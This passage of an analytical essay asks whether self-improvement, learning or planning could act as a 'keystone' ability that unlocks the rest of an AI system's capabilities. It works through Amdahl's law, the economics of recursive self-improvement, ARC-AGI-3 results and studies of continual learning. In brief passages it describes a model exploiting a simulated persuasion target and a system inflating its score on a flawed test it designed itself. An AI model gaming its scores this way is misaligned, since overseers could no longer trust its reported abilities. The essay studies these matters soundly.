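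Kirgis and colleagues also ran a small test of self-improvement. After their pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the records of what had gone wrong and asked it to improve the instructions and software around the research agent. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. This is a small example of the weakest-link problem, since Fable 5's poor judgment about evidence spoiled its attempt to fix the same weakness in the agent. But this was only one attempt, and Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research.

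### Amdahl's law

Even without good taste, an AI system that does the rest of the work can speed up research. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the size of the gain. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in AI research 50 times faster. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 21.6 days, with 20 for the unchanged part and 1.6 for the rest. The whole project would be only about 4.6 times faster, and the unchanged fifth of the work would take up 93% of the time.

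| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 50 times faster | Overall gain if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 33.6 | 100 |

Making AI faster at what it already does well soon adds little. An infinitely fast programmer would raise the gain in the second row only from 4.6 to 5, while extending AI's help from 80% to 95% of the work would more than triple the gain. The work AI can't do therefore matters more as AI improves at the rest. Anthropic has found that engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck.

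The formula uses the share of research time that coding used to take, not Claude's 80% share of merged code, and research also involves meetings, decisions and waiting for experiments to finish. The effect of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported likewise depends on how much of the research process it applies to. If it applied to two thirds of everything that determines the pace of research, the pace would double. If it applied to only a third, with the rest depending on computing power, the pace would rise by a third.

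A gain of 4.6 still depends on people to do the remaining fifth, so the AI isn't improving itself, but the next model may still arrive much sooner. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk assessment for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. With people supplying the taste, AI systems could acquire new skills quickly without having every skill that research requires, though the new skills would be the ones those people decided to work on.

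### Whether each improvement pays for the next

Amdahl's law describes a single gain, but an intelligence explosion needs gains that compound from one model to the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when gains would compound this way. It defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power for training.

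Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

They measure capability with Epoch AI's index. "Better algorithms" means needing less computing power to train a model of a given capability.

1. The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
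2. The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5. Halving the computing power that a given capability requires therefore adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. The effect of capability on research effort is the unknown. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

For self-improvement to sustain itself, each additional point of capability must therefore raise research effort by about 15%, which is enough to add about one more point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

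Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises productivity by no more than about 9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when the evidence didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and Opus 4.8 is 16 points above it. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold for the gain to reach 15% per point. At 9%, one point of progress leads to a little over half a point more, then to about a third of a point, and the effect dies away.

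The threshold is based on algorithms improving threefold a year, but the paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold. With that estimate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which 9% would exceed. However, research effort may also be growing faster than it used to, which would raise the threshold. I trust the formula more than either number. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and they expect the effect of capability on research to keep increasing.

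An acceleration could also start and then stall. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same and AI can improve only one, AI can at most halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and think AI's uneven abilities make growth spurts likely. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also end a growth spurt, however good the researchers are.

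### A few insights or many pieces

Whether self-improvement could fix all of a system's weaknesses depends on what makes it capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into the design of minds could raise ability in almost everything. He liked to compare chimpanzees with people. Their brains have similar designs, and evolution had only a few million years to produce the differences, yet only people have gone to the Moon. An AI that could redesign itself might make a similar leap very quickly, and the project that built it might get far ahead of the rest of the world.

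Hanson thought intelligence was more like a city or an economy, which works well because it has accumulated many useful things. On this view, AI improves through thousands of separate methods and pieces of knowledge. No single team discovers most of them, and teams copy or buy what others have found, so one system is unlikely to get far ahead by working on itself. Hanson was sympathetic to Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer piece by piece. Yudkowsky considered the project hopeless.

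Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games and surpassed all earlier programs within weeks. Yudkowsky saw this as support for his view that a simple, general method could replace a lot of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that being good at everything might still require many parts.

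Evidence from language models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. General training improved most of the models' skills together, which seems closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Cyc, but it required an enormous amount of human writing. Cunningham and colleagues quote one researcher's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", which would support Hanson's position. So would Anthropic's account of progress as mostly fixing what breaks.

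Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views have much the same consequences for keystones as Epoch AI's "contingent" and "deep" worlds. Self-improvement could also start more easily if Hanson is right, because current AI systems are good at working through a long list of small, well-defined improvements. If Yudkowsky is right, the system must find a deep insight, which would probably take the exceptional research taste that current systems seem to lack.

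### Whether the gains reach persuasion and judgment

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. In their model, the narrow capabilities can accelerate without the broad ones. They think this is the more likely outcome in the near term because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. A system could then keep getting better at optimizing training code while its judgment about people or business barely improved. But they also describe how a narrow system might discover a method that lets models learn from very few examples while they are in use, which could help with nearly every skill.

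Persuasion may not belong with the slow skills. An experimenter can measure how much people donate after talking to an AI, which gives a clear score but requires real people and money. Simulated people are cheaper, but a model could learn to exploit the simulation, like the negotiator in the opening example. By June 2026, AI systems were already better than professional canvassers in text chats, so persuasion may need no further improvement for some aims.

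Judgment is harder because people often disagree about what good judgment would have been, or find out only years later. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this argument about safety research, saying that some important tasks are so fuzzy that people and AI agents could both miss the same errors. The research would then look convincing, and everyone would wrongly believe it had worked.

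The study of the ten alignment faults shows how a fuzzy problem can become easier. Automated researchers could reduce even sycophancy, which sounds like a matter of opinion, because other people had built benchmarks for it. Someone might do the same for parts of research taste, for instance by recording thousands of decisions to continue or abandon a project and how each project turned out. But building a good test also takes judgment, and METR's November result suggests that models are still poor at it. If a system trained its judgment on a bad test of its own design, its score would go up even if its judgment didn't improve, and it would have no way to detect the difference.

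## Learning and planning as more basic candidates

People acquire most of their skills by practising, noticing what went wrong and trying again. They do this without copying themselves, hiring anyone or doing AI research, the three abilities usually said to unlock all others. An AI system that could learn the same way might not need those abilities either, because it could simply learn to negotiate or run a business. Planning is another candidate, since a good planner can often arrange things so that it doesn't need a skill it lacks. Learning and planning both sound more like single abilities than self-improvement does.

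### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the real task differed from the practice. Skill is only the output of this learning process. A developer can produce skill at any one task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a program that beats everyone at chess may be unable to learn draughts.

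To express how far a task differs from the practice, Chollet uses H, the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job:

generalization difficulty = H(solution, given the practice program) / H(solution)

The "practice program" is the shortest program that handles all the practice cases perfectly. If a good solution takes 1,000 bits, the difficulty is 0.1 when the practice program supplies all but 100 of them and 0.9 when it supplies only 100. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly, but the idea applies to missing skills. For example, a system that practises persuasion on simulated donors faces a higher difficulty with real donors than one that practised on real donors.

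Learning also depends on assumptions. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no method does better than random guessing when you average its results over every possible problem. A learner does well where its built-in assumptions fit the task. People, for example, are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very crude rule of thumb when asked for the longest route. An AI system could likewise learn some skills efficiently and others very poorly, in which case its ability to learn would be uneven too.

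For simplicity, Chollet assumes that a system starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge, and leaves learning across a lifetime as an extension. A keystone capability needs learning that lasts, because a system that works out how to negotiate and forgets by the next day still lacks that skill.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills. That may be right, but it hardly affects the search for a capability that unlocks all others. A system that could efficiently learn any skill it lacked would have such a capability, whether or not we called it intelligence.

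### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests around his definition. The latest, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small video games that the foundation designed to be unlike existing ones. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few buttons, but gets no instructions or stated goal. Winning requires exploring, building a model of how the game works, inferring the goal, and planning and carrying out a series of moves. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

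Models have failed at these parts separately. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays in May 2026. The most common failure was seeing what a button did without working out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed by its sixth move that one button rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern. In another, it misunderstood what a click did but still won the first level in 37 moves, because the level happened to be forgiving. It then relied on the same mistaken theory in the second level, where the theory didn't work, and never recovered. The model had explored, remembered and received clear feedback, but it drew the wrong conclusion from winning.

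The scoring rewards fast learning. A player who finishes a level gets

level score = (human moves / player's moves)²

up to a small bonus for beating the human figure, which is roughly the median among people who finished that level. Taking twice as many moves therefore earns 25%.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score, so a model that completed only the first level of every game, at human speed, would have scored about 6.7%. Opus 4.6 was failing to learn most of the games even at the first level. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

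The foundation says that people can solve all the games, but this doesn't necessarily mean that any one person can solve them all. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two finished it.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, using a different harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes down. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. On that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result on the standard one, so preserving earlier work evidently helped more than thinking harder about each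 move.

OpenAI had found something similar in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarize its history. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. Under the official harness, Sol could see its recent moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

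The same model did much worse without memory, so memory is a separate requirement for learning. But it was easy to supply, because any customer can switch on the two settings, and a system that had to provide them itself would need some fairly simple software.

Other kinds of support do more of the system's learning for it. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around strategies for a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings as fair but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. The same distinction is useful for keystones. A system given somewhere to store what it learns is still doing the learning, but one that needs a harness built by someone who already understands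 the task can't use that harness to acquire a skill that nobody around it has.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly compares Astra's 62.7% on the private games with Sol's 7.8%, because both scores come from the standard harness. The 99.9% score is more relevant to what Astra could learn in practice, since few people would deploy a model with its memory switched off.

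### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The same move in the same position always has the same result. Nothing in the game changes while the player thinks, and it is clear who won when a level ends. Someone learning to negotiate has none of these advantages. An offer that pleases one person can insult another, and the negotiator can't start over with the person they insulted as if the offer had never been made.

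A high score may also reflect practice at this kind of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this as a general risk of tests based on Chollet's definition. The foundation thinks this happened with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the numbering or named the test.

Opus 5's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, are a more recent warning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though he can't see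 Anthropic's data.

Even so, practice alone seems unlikely to explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months, because the scored games are private and differ from the public ones. With OpenAI's harness, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The best models now seem good at learning within a task when the feedback is clear and the rules don't change.

### Learning that lasts

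A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so whatever it works out during a job is lost afterwards unless someone retrains the model or the system stores that information outside the weights.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of helping a model retain what it learns, using a small model with 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. In another, it had to update facts that had changed on Wikipedia without altering the rest of its knowledge.

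| Type of method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the model's instructions | Learns the current task quickly | Loses much of the gain when the task changes |
| Training with the model's earlier version as a teacher | Accumulates skills steadily | Slow to replace outdated facts |
| Reinforcement learning from scores | Updates facts well | Sensitive to errors in the scores |
| Compressing past information | Saves memory and computing power | Adds little new skill |

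One method of the first type raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain vanished after the biology stage. Larger models may forget less, but the study's conclusion that continual learning "is not a single capability" doesn't depend only on how much they forget. Keeping old skills conflicts with replacing old facts, so a learner must judge which beliefs to protect.

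An agent can learn by storing written lessons instead of changing its weights, but this takes judgment too. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent that learns a rule from bugs at the boundaries of a range. If the rule goes into a shared memory, the agent may retrieve it later while fixing a problem with the order of items. The agent therefore has to recognize when not to use the rule, as well as remember it.

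*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests lasting learning on tasks closer to paid work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same job, where later assignments build on earlier ones. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. It can keep notes and reusable procedures, but its weights don't change. The best of 17 systems, built on Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. Giving agents detailed feedback after a failure and one more try raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

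The best system finished five assignments in a row 23.3% of the time. If it had the same chance of passing every assignment it reached, that chance would be about 75%, and it would pass about 45% of all assignments, which is close to the actual figure. So these totals give no sign that experience made the later assignments easier for it. They can't rule that out either, because the later assignments may be harder, and an agent can fail one either because it never learned a lesson or because it is bad at that kind of work.

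The same paper ranks learners by how much they decide for themselves. At the lowest of five tiers, fixed rules determine what an agent learns and when. At the second, the agent makes these choices for goals that someone else has set, and at the third it can do so in unfamiliar fields without people designing a new procedure. At the fourth, it also designs its own investigations, and at the fifth it also chooses which research problems to pursue, which requires research taste. *Continual Learning Exam* places current agents at the first tier, with signs of the second. A system that set out alone to acquire an unfamiliar skill would need to reach at least the third.

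Learning therefore needs exploration, memory, usable feedback and judgment about what to learn, so it is a combination, as expected from premise 1 of the objection. But it looks like a useful keystone in one respect, because learning a skill requires little of that skill beforehand. For example, someone can start practising persuasion without already being persuasive.

### Planning around a missing skill

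A planner chooses the steps towards a goal and their order. In the earlier fault trees, planning can find another branch of an OR, but it can't remove a requirement from an AND. A cook who can't make pastry can plan a dinner that ends with fruit. If the cook has promised the guests apple pie, even an excellent plan will require pastry, and it will mainly be useful for showing that the cook needs lessons or a bakery.

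Astra's play in one ARC-AGI-3 game shows both possibilities. The game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In a separate test described by ARC Prize, Astra could write and run programs while it played. It first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added programs for the combat rules and the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what had happened.

Suppose a player can't keep track of several patrols in its head, so it can't win by working everything out move by move. If it can program, it could win by writing a program to do the tracking. It would then have planned around its weakness by finding a task that suits its strengths. If the player has nowhere to run programs, this approach fails too. It can still write down "calculate where the patrols will be", but it can't do the calculation.

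This example illustrates how planning could replace a missing skill, but it doesn't prove that it did. Astra did extremely well on the private games without such programs, so it could probably have won this game without them too.

The fourth program matters because a plan can only be as good as the understanding of the world it relies on. In the May replays, Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory and act on it energetically. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to name the right one, but it often failed to turn the idea into a plan. In one game, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second controllable character but never committed to using them. Opus 4.7 needed a better theory, while GPT-5.5 needed to act on the theory it had, and describing both as "bad at planning" would miss this difference.

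A system also has to identify its own weaknesses to plan around them. Better planning gives it more options to consider but doesn't improve its other skills, so a system that overestimates its ability to persuade people will keep choosing plans that fail.

Planning by itself does little to unlock other capabilities when every possible plan requires a skill the system lacks. It is more useful combined with learning, because the system can identify what to practise by seeing where a plan would fail.

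### Brains, culture and human dominance

Humans seem to be a real example of one ability unlocking many others. Bostrom began his chapter on superpowers by claiming that we dominate other animals because we have a slightly expanded set of mental faculties. If he is right, a modest improvement in some general ability can eventually lead to farming, medicine and nuclear weapons, none of which our ancestors had when the improvement occurred.

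In the review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, Ernest Davis replied that brain size and complexity had increased much more before humans appeared, without any such effect. Elephants have much larger brains than mice but have not taken over the world, and he suggested that a superintelligent computer might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, rather than as a person does.

Davis's point refutes the view that power grows in step with brain size, but there could still be a threshold. One participant in *Superintelligence 8* thought human intelligence was only slightly above the level needed to accumulate knowledge over generations. Reaching that level could matter enormously even if every earlier increase in brain size had mattered little.

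On this account, people owe much of their ability to culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people thrive because they learn from one another, and that they are not especially good at surviving by their wits. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Aboriginal people living there made cakes from a fern called nardoo. The starving explorers ate nardoo too, but they did not copy the full method of preparation that makes it safe. Burke and Wills died, and their companion John King survived because the local people took him in.

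The psychologist Michael Tomasello puts more weight on particular social abilities, such as sharing goals and intentions. In a 2007 study, he and his colleagues gave the same set of tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from a demonstration.

The timing of human success doesn't settle the dispute. The participant who proposed the threshold thought that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to us, although their brains were much like ours, which favours culture as the explanation. Another participant replied that people had already spread across the planet by then, which chimpanzees never did. But moving into cold places takes clothing and fire, and people teach each other how to make both.

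The accounts differ on whether a single ability unlocks the others. Bostrom's suggests that one does, and that a small increase in it has large effects. Davis's objection gives us no reason to expect such an ability. Tomasello's account suggests that there may be one but that it is social, so a brilliant solitary problem-solver could lack it. On Henrich's account, unlocking other abilities depends on a population and its store of knowledge, and an individual who leaves both behind loses much of the benefit.

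Henrich's account also offers some support for AI keystones. Language models learn from a huge written record of human culture, and one copy can pass its notes to another without error. They have more trouble acquiring know-how that nobody wrote down, such as the experience of the laboratory scientist who advised Toner's husband.

### A short learning rule can need a great deal

A mechanism can be simple while the conditions for using it are not. The basic rule for training a language model fits on one line:

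new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the error)

The slope shows how the error changes as each weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. Repeating this step billions of times can train models to program, translate and play chess. The rule is simple, but it is a small part of what learning requires. Learning also takes examples, computers and a measure of error that reflects what we want.

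Chollet's definitions allow the same mistake. In his framework, a system is capable of learning a task if some sequence of practice and feedback would teach it the task, even if the system couldn't find or arrange that sequence itself. A child who never comes across a violin may still be capable of learning to play one in this sense.

These conditions are harder to meet for some skills than for others. Suppose, for illustration, that a system needs 10,000 attempts with feedback to become good at something. In a grid game, it could get them quickly and cheaply. If each attempt is a ten-minute conversation with a possible donor, they would take about 69 days in sequence. A thousand copies talking at once could finish in 100 minutes, if they could find 10,000 willing people and combine their lessons without the kind of forgetting seen in the eight-method comparison. If each attempt is a five-year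 research plan, the thousand copies would need ten rounds, or 50 years, and enough computing power to carry out all the plans.
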